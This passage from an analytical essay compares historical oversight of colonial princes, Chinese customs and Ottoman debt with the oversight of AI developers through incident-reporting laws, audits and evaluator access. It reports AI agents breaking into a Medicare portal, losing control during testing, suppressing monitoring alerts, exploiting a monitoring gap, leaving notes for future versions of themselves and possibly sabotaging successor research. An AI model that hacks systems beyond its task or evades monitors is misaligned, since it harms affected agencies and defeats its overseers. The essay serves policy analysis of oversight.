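That summer the Company was preparing a campaign against the Pindaris, bands of mounted raiders, and one of its senior officers encouraged the Peshwa to raise troops for it, which he did. Elphinstone later told a friend that the Peshwa had used this request as cover to gather about 25,000 cavalry and half as many infantry at Poona, and had tried to win over the Company's Indian soldiers. Because the Company had wanted him to raise troops, the size of his army did not at first prove that he was hostile.

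Elphinstone worked out what was happening and moved the Company's brigade to a safer place before the Peshwa attacked on 5 November 1817. The brigade won the battle. In a dispatch the next day, printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, Elphinstone described the Peshwa's military preparations, his refusal to send any of the troops away from Poona, and their threatening position near the British camp. The Company annexed most of the Peshwa's territory in 1818.

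Elphinstone learned what he knew mainly from informants and from an army he could see from his house. His power over foreign correspondence added little, because the Peshwa did not put his plans in letters he expected him to read. Elphinstone did not trust the post either. He had stopped writing to the Resident at Sindhia's court because he feared that someone would intercept his letters and that their contents would influence Sindhia's decisions.

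The treaties also gave the Peshwa more to hide. A ruler could lose land, money or his throne for any breach that a Resident discovered, so his court had a strong reason to deceive the Resident. The people being watched may therefore volunteer less to an overseer who gains the power to punish, and the overseer must be able to find out more without their help.

### Counting the cargo in China

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service was better placed to do this. It began in Shanghai in 1854. Rebels had driven out the Chinese customs officials, and foreign consuls arranged with the local authorities for foreigners to run the customs house. Robert Hart, an Irishman, headed the service from 1863 until his death in 1911. By the mid-1890s he employed roughly 700 foreigners and 3,500 Chinese.

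In Hart's time, the foreign-led customs service assessed duties but did not hold the money. When a foreign ship reached a port open to trade, Hart's staff took its list of cargo, inspected the goods and calculated the duty, usually about 5% of their value. The merchant paid the duty into a bank under a Chinese official, the superintendent of customs. Hart's staff released the cargo only after the merchant brought them the receipt.

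This procedure gave Beijing two records of the same money. Suppose merchants at a port owe 100,000 taels of silver in a quarter, and local officials keep 30,000 for themselves. If Beijing has only the officials' report, it sees 70,000 taels and no sign of theft. If Hart's office has separately assessed 100,000, Beijing can see that

100,000 − 70,000 = 30,000 taels

are missing, and it knows which port to ask. The local officials cannot conceal the gap by changing their own books. They would have to bribe or mislead Hart's staff as well, and Hart paid well and dismissed people for corruption.

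Whether overseers can see things for themselves or must rely on the people they oversee matters more than how long the reports are. The American payroll in Afghanistan contained hundreds of thousands of names, but Afghan officers supplied most of them. A customs examiner who opened a crate could see what was inside without relying on the merchant or the superintendent. He could still make mistakes or take a bribe, but the people whose honesty was in question had not chosen what he saw.

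The service knew much less about trade it did not handle. For many years Chinese junks carried opium and other goods from Hong Kong to the mainland outside its control, and it opened stations to deal with this traffic only in 1887. Provincial governments ran separate inland taxes. If merchants landed goods subject to another 20,000 taels of duty on an unwatched beach, Hart's records and the superintendent's would match, but both would omit that duty.

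Annual revenue grew from about 8 million taels in the mid-1860s to about 35 million in 1910. Historians often credit Hart's administration, but trade also expanded and the service began collecting additional taxes, so the increase does not measure how much theft his administration prevented.

Hart told his staff in 1864 that they worked for "a Chinese and not a Foreign Service". He had good reason to mean it, because the Chinese government had dismissed his predecessor, Horatio Nelson Lay, in 1863, after Lay bought a fleet of warships for China and tried to arrange for its commander to take orders only through him. Hart depended on officials in Beijing who could dismiss him too, and they benefited from his figures because he helped them get money out of the provinces.

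But Hart also served foreign interests. Treaties that China had signed under military pressure limited the tariff. Customs revenue secured foreign loans, and in 1898 Britain obtained a promise that the inspector-general would be British for as long as British trade with China exceeded that of any other country. No Chinese employee headed a customs port under Hart. The Chinese government wanted accurate accounts, but it had never freely chosen to have foreigners keep them.

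### The bondholders' tax office

European creditors went further in the Ottoman Empire and collected the money themselves. The empire announced in 1875 that it could not pay its debts in full. In December 1881 Sultan Abdulhamid II issued a decree that reduced the debt from about £191 million to £106 million and assigned certain taxes to the bondholders, including those on salt, spirits, stamps, fish and silk.

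A seven-member council ran the new Ottoman Public Debt Administration. Bondholders in Britain and the Netherlands shared one seat. Bondholders in France, Germany, Italy and Austria-Hungary had one each, as did Ottoman bondholders and a group of creditors with a prior claim. The Ottoman government could send a commissioner to meetings, but he had no vote.

By 1912 the Administration employed nearly 9,000 people, most of them Ottoman subjects, while the finance ministry had about 5,500. It handled between a quarter and a third of the state's revenue. If salt revenue fell in one province, the council could ask its own collectors there why, instead of relying on a minister's explanation. It also kept the money until it had paid the bondholders, so the government could not divert it first.

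The council knew much less about the rest of the budget. Ministers could overspend elsewhere or borrow more without it showing in the salt accounts. The council's own staff could also lie to it, since an organisation of 9,000 people has local managers who want to please headquarters. When an overseer collects its own data, some of the risk of false reporting moves to its own staff.

At first the arrangement gave the government little reason to help, because almost any additional revenue went to the bondholders. In 1903 the two sides agreed that, once the assigned taxes had yielded about 2.16 million Ottoman lira in a year, the government would receive 75% of the rest. An extra 100,000 lira from catching salt smugglers would then bring the treasury

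0.75 × 100,000 = 75,000 lira.

A governor who helped the Administration was now also raising money for his own government. The change gave ministers, even if they were no more honest than before, a reason to want the smuggling found.

Tobacco caused more trouble. From the 1880s a foreign-owned company held the tobacco monopoly and paid part of its proceeds to the Administration. Growers resented the prices it paid, and many sold to smugglers instead. The company's armed guards fought the smugglers, and many people died. Its books recorded only the tobacco sold to it, so they became a less accurate guide to the harvest as its conduct drove more growers away.

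### American command in South Korea

Before the Korean War, the United States had about 500 military advisers in South Korea. Like Vann later in South Vietnam, they could not give orders. Weeks before North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950, the head of the advisory group publicly praised the South Korean army as the best "shooting army outside the United States". His staff had told Washington that the army was short of supplies, but few people expected it to lose Seoul in three days, as it did.

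On 14 July Syngman Rhee, the South Korean president, placed his forces under General Douglas MacArthur's command while hostilities lasted. In Metz's terms, the Americans had gone from persuasion to command, since MacArthur's subordinates could now move South Korean divisions. American advisers worked inside those divisions and their regiments.

The advisers reported to American headquarters through their own channel. If a South Korean commander reported that his regiment was holding a ridge, the adviser beside him could report that it had left. In South Vietnam, Vann's superiors also received conflicting accounts, but they could argue about them for weeks. An American general in Korea had a strong reason to find out by nightfall which report was true, because his own troops were on the next ridge.

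The United States also had a record of South Korea's equipment losses, because it supplied most of the army's weapons. If South Korean officers described a retreat as orderly, their requests for replacement rifles and guns would still show what the troops had left behind. In the spring of 1951 Rhee asked Washington to equip ten more divisions, and American commanders replied that his army had already lost enough equipment to fit out ten divisions.

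The Americans acted on what they learned. General James Van Fleet, commander of the American Eighth Army, abolished a South Korean corps that had collapsed under a Chinese attack in May 1951. He and his superiors refused to discuss new divisions until the South Korean army had better leaders. They also began rotating its divisions out of the front line for nine weeks of basic training. The army had improved considerably by 1953, though longer experience, more artillery and a more static war probably helped too.

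American officers commanded South Korea's troops, but this gave them little information about what the country's leaders did outside that command. In the winter of 1950–51, officers of the National Defence Corps, a militia, stole money meant for food and clothing, and tens of thousands of conscripts reportedly died of hunger and cold. The corps relied on the South Korean budget rather than American depots. Members of South Korea's National Assembly exposed the theft.

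Rhee also surprised the Americans. He opposed the armistice they were negotiating, which depended partly on the fate of prisoners of war. On 18 June 1953 South Korean guards let thousands of North Korean prisoners out of their camps, and about 27,000 escaped in all. The guards were formally under American-led command, but Rhee had sent the order through a military police organisation that answered to him. The Americans knew where his divisions were and how much ammunition they had, but not what he had told a few trusted officers to do.

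### Coercion and accurate figures

These arrangements make poor models of government. The Company, the European powers and the bondholders used force or financial pressure to obtain privileges they would never have accepted at home. South Korea had a better reason to agree, since it was close to defeat, but it too consented under extreme pressure. Better information could also harm the people it described. Fisher notes that the Resident in Awadh toured the kingdom in 1849 and 1850 to survey its condition before the Company decided to annex it. The Company annexed Awadh in 1856, and the kingdom became a centre of the revolt against British rule in 1857.

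An accurate customs return does not justify the treaty that put a foreigner in the customs house. It is also weak evidence of what a legitimate overseer would achieve, because people who cheat a foreign tax collector might pay one who worked for a government they had chosen. Some of the concealment in these cases was resistance, and the Peshwa had good reason to think he would lose his independence if he were candid.

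Coercion also does not explain why some outsiders learned more than others. The Resident at Poona had an army behind him but could not see the Peshwa's secret correspondence. The government Hart worked for could dismiss him, yet he knew what a ship had unloaded because his staff had inspected it. His most useful method, measuring independently before the interested party could edit the result, does not require imperial power. Auditors use it when they ask a bank directly for a client's balance.

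AI evaluators already do some of this. When METR runs its own tests on a model, it produces its own data, within the limits of its access, whereas an attestation from OpenAI is only the company's report. An evaluator with a direct feed from the system that schedules a developer's training runs could see that a large run had started without being told by an employee. The feed would miss any run started outside that system, as a customs house misses goods that are taken around it. It would also not show why managers had started a run or what they had agreed to do with the model afterwards.

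## Legal duties to inform, and proposals for stronger audits

A developer can end an evaluator's access by not renewing an agreement, but a legal duty to report applies whether or not the developer agrees to it. Several governments have created such duties for AI companies since 2024. How much an overseer learns from one depends on who must receive the report, which events must be reported, how soon the report is due, what the penalties are for failing to report or making a false statement, and whether anyone can check what the developer reports.

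### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also regulate frontier developers.

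SB 813 and AB 1405 are California bills about the private bodies that would check AI companies. Neither had become law by the end of 2025, and the table describes their 2025 versions. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* says that Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards but does not name them, so either bill may have changed or passed since. The table omits Illinois's SB 315 because its final terms and status are unconfirmed.

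| Rule | Status | Who must learn what | How soon | Penalty | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, about serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
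| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, about critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general, by suing |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new state office, about safety incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | The attorney general, by suing |
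| California SB 813 | Bill | Private bodies would certify developers that meet their standards | No incident deadline | Loss of certification, and with it some protection from lawsuits | The certifying body |
| California AB 1405 | Bill | AI auditors would enrol in a public state register | No incident deadline | Falls on auditors, not developers | The public, by reporting auditors' misconduct |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No legal duty | None | None | An external auditor and a board committee |

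The European rules give the Commission the powers closest to a bank examiner's. It can fine a company that gives it misleading information, and if a developer's documents are not enough to answer a question, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by saying that none did. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as death or injury because a model escaped control, was stolen or was tampered with; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

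In the accord, the companies promise "robust internal controls", but they follow it voluntarily, and CBS News quotes a description of it as a "statement of principles". A company could appoint the auditor and the committee and still keep an embarrassing incident to itself without breaking any law.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent an internal test question about medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

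The agent broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The company's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

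Nobody read the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That reliance on the email matters more than the delay, because a government can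 object to late notice only if it eventually learns of the breach.

None of the rules in the table specifically governed a breach of an Australian website, although SB 53 already bound OpenAI as a California company. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August at the latest. Suppose all the rules had applied to it and their deadlines ran from that date.

| Rule | Deadline | Days before the actual email | Did the breach qualify? |
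|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | 17 August | 24 | Arguably |
| SB 53 | 27 August | 14 | Almost certainly not |
| SB 813, AB 1405, White House Accord | None | – | No |

The Code is the most likely of the three to have required earlier notice, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could still have argued that reading aggregate statistics and program files was not serious. SB 53 would have required no notice, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI's monitors. New York's deadline is the shortest, but lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, so its definition would probably have excluded the breach too, and the deadline would not have applied.

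Even under the European rule, the report would have gone to a regulator. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify the organisation whose system its agent broke into, although it was Services Australia that had to repair the portal.

The Code does address Kwon's reason for waiting, by having a company send an initial report with what it knows, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolution. OpenAI has since voluntarily taken similar steps. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors training models in real time and that it alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, the company also supports mandatory reporting.

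Real-time monitoring would have helped Australia more than any reporting deadline. The breach went unreported for 83 days, and OpenAI may not have known about it for as many as 54 of them. A law that made OpenAI report the breach as soon as it knew would therefore have shortened the delay by 29 days or a little more. Because a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report, a law that punishes late reports but not poor monitoring gives it a reason not to search.

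### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. Bonta sued on 16 November.

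The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and created a public nuisance. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims.

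Bonta also alleges that OpenAI kept the state poorly informed. His office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, so nobody outside knows how far the problem extends (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", self-serving blog posts, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders, according to a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If this is accurate, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas but gave the state little that it could not already have read.

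OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Its spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. OpenAI's account and the state's are partly compatible, since a company can give several briefings and still leave written questions unanswered. The court may have to decide whether OpenAI left such questions unanswered.

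The penalties under these general laws are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted every incident once against the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for past incidents. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost far more.

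The lawsuit may be most useful for the information it brings out. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side can demand the other's evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. The attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers all materials on any earlier intrusion by an OpenAI model and on any notes that a model apparently left for future versions of itself. METR and Redwood's inquiry had to leave out any wider pattern of this kind. Florida has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless it has third-party oversight, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* in Tom's Hardware.

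The complaint mentions an incident that fits SB 53 better than the Medicare breach does. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If they did so deceptively and materially raised catastrophic risk by doing it, the law would have required OpenAI to report the incident to the state within 15 days. The developer first judges whether an incident meets these conditions, and the state learns of it only if the developer decides that it does.

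### Protection for insiders

An employee who thinks the developer has judged wrongly can go to the authorities, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign away the right to report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report.

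This would protect a safety researcher who took a qualifying concern to Bonta's office, which has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch. It does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients, so an OpenAI engineer who told METR about the same danger would have to rely on other laws or the company's policy. It also does not cover contractors, or employees in unrelated jobs, though an accountant or a recruiter may also see relevant emails.

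The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. In limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act, it also protects people who go to the press. New York's RAISE Act adds no special protection, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety to a supervisor or a public body.

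None of these laws would settle the dispute over Korbak, Balesni and Wang. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling information, and a court would have to decide whether they had made a protected report and whether the company punished them for it. If a law protected reports to accredited evaluators, the next employee in Korbak's position would at least know which conversations were safe. The law would need an exception for trade secrets that have no bearing on risk, or a disloyal employee could use it to justify leaking them.

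### Iraq's declared sites

All these reporting duties depend on what the developer chooses to classify and declare. Nuclear inspectors learned the limits of that approach in Iraq.

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. It agreed to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha. They counted the declared fuel, compared it with Iraq's records and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites.

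The inspectors' figures were correct, but they showed only whether any declared material was missing. A state that planned to use other material could pass every inspection. The agency had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it needed a reason, and routine visits to declared fuel did not provide one.

The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June that year a team at a military base near Fallujah saw trucks leaving with enrichment equipment. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors got photographs. Iraq then admitted to parts of the programme.

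In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. Those that do must declare much more, including research that doesn't use nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also take environmental samples. Enrichment leaves tiny particles on walls and in dust, so inspectors can use a swab to find out that a declaration is false without relying on the person who wrote it. If they find an inconsistency, the agency can ask to see places the state has not declared.

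The protocol gives inspectors only limited access. A state can refuse to join, and it can shield commercial or security-sensitive details during a visit as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Refusal may indicate that a state is hiding something, but someone has to act on it. Inspectors had already found a discrepancy in North Korea's declared plutonium when it rejected a special inspection in 1993, and it later built a bomb.

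An AI evaluator who tests only the models on a developer's list is in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha before 1991, who checked only what Iraq had declared. Software is easier to hide than an enrichment plant and leaves no physical residue to sample. But large training runs use electricity and thousands of chips, so an evaluator with independent records of either could detect an undeclared run and ask what it was for.

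### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry a label showing how much the auditor could have missed. Their lowest AI Assurance Level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general.

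At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the whole company. The proposal sets this level as the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The auditor takes less on trust at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where it can rule out deception that would have changed its conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so the proposal calls for companies and philanthropists to fund the missing technology and run early pilots.

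The Medicare breach shows the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit of a released model could have been accurate without covering the internal agent involved. An AAL-2 auditor examining the whole company could have asked who reviewed the logs of internal tests, and how soon after the tests ended. In July 2026, an honest answer would have exposed the problem, even if nobody yet knew about Medicare. But a company determined to hide a breach could still have deceived that auditor.

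Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers, and widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a redacted version. Each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true.

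The last rule matters more than it may seem because it stops developers from citing outdated findings. Suppose an auditor finds a developer's monitoring adequate on the assumption that agents cannot reach the internet. If an agent reaches the internet in March, the finding lapses then, and the developer can't keep citing it until the next annual report.

### METR's terms and Apollo's argument

On 14 October 2026 METR set out how it wanted to work with developers, asking for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of redactions. These requests are modest compared with AAL-4, but each would fix a problem that METR or another evaluator had already encountered.

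In a private interview, an engineer could describe a skipped test without a manager present and without a request for attestation that would identify her as the source. Prompt publication matters because a finding can be out of date before readers see it. METR and Redwood Research did not have the right to disclose redactions in their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and said they expected greater transparency in future.

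METR had already proposed that companies log every case in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst cases. The Decoder notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report in May documented 44 such cases across four companies. To find root causes, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Evaluators could also use a complete log to see which incidents had occurred.

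Apollo Research argues that none of this works well from outside the company, because a model could cause harm during internal use, before it is launched. For example, it could sabotage the research that produces its successor, and an evaluator who arrives just before launch could be too late to prevent this. Apollo therefore wants evaluators inside the company during training and internal use.

Evaluators from Apollo embedded at a developer would find some of what an inspector at Tuwaitha finds by walking into the next building, but only if they can choose what to examine and whom to speak to. A team that may examine only one training run and speak only to selected staff works on site without that freedom. The terms now in force at Anthropic and OpenAI differ greatly on this point.

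### Cotra's case for public evidence

Cotra thinks much of this discussion has the order wrong. An auditor checks a company against a standard, but there is no agreed standard for the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a capable model might try to undermine human control, and no company has published a set of safety claims that covers all the important questions. She eventually wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but thinks people first need to know what the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.

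Until then, a verdict of "adequate" mostly reflects the evaluator's judgement. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to act more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust METR to report honestly what it saw, but not its interpretation.

She gives two reasons for publication besides keeping evaluators honest. Companies learn how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring mainly by reading what they publish, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. She says people have tried it and found it very hard. Publication also brings in scientists outside AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than employees do from moving fast, so they may prefer a different trade-off between safety and speed.

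Her own example, the Hugging Face report, included an appendix on methods, and she believes a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as she can. But METR did not publish its code or the prompts it gave its analysis agents. Given how many mistakes those agents made, other researchers would have good reason to want both.

Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, argue that publication alone can't produce well-founded trust, because an expert has to examine a company's secrets in private. The two proposals suit different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A private auditor can already check questions of fact, such as whether a company ran the test it promised before a launch or told a hacked agency within five days, and doesn't need a theory of AI risk to do so. Whether a model is safe enough to train further is a scientific judgement on which competent people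 disagree, and Cotra is right that an auditor's confidential approval is worth little there.

### What developers and sceptics object to

Developers' main objection concerns trade secrets. CNA noted that Reuters had reported earlier in October that AI companies feared evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator's staff may later join a rival. In the monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the premises. Brundage and colleagues propose adding cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Unlike a publication veto, such measures protect secrets without restricting what an evaluator may conclude.

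Security sometimes justifies temporary secrecy. If METR had published the monitoring exploit on the day it found it, anyone able to influence an OpenAI agent could have tried it. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Delaying publication until an outsider confirms the fixes would be a better response to this risk than permanent redaction. In the Medicare case, the developer should similarly tell the affected agency at once and the public after the agency has fixed the flaw.

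Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for small ones. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 specialised chips, according to Information Age. At $500,000 a day, it would cost more than $180 million a year. No non-profit evaluator could repeat the search and no start-up could afford to run it, so an outside auditor would have to check the search method and test samples, as METR and Redwood did with the message board. SB 53 already applies some of its duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small developers but would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

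More auditing may also bring capture. SB 813 would have let private certifying bodies compete for developers' business and would have given certified developers some protection in court. Developers would prefer the most lenient certifier, and a certifier that lost clients by being strict might relax its standards. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms so that companies cannot shop around, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. AB 1405's register would do less, but it would let the public report misconduct and see who calls themselves an AI auditor.

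All of this requires qualified people. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has raised the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. AI companies want the same people and can usually pay them more. If a legislature required deep audits of every frontier developer next year, many developers would have to hire auditors who had never examined a frontier model, and a developer could satisfy the law with a report that its own researchers would not take seriously. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their specialists. A legislature could also begin with the few largest developers and with questions of fact, such as whether a company reported its incidents on time. An experienced security auditor could answer these without being an expert on AI.
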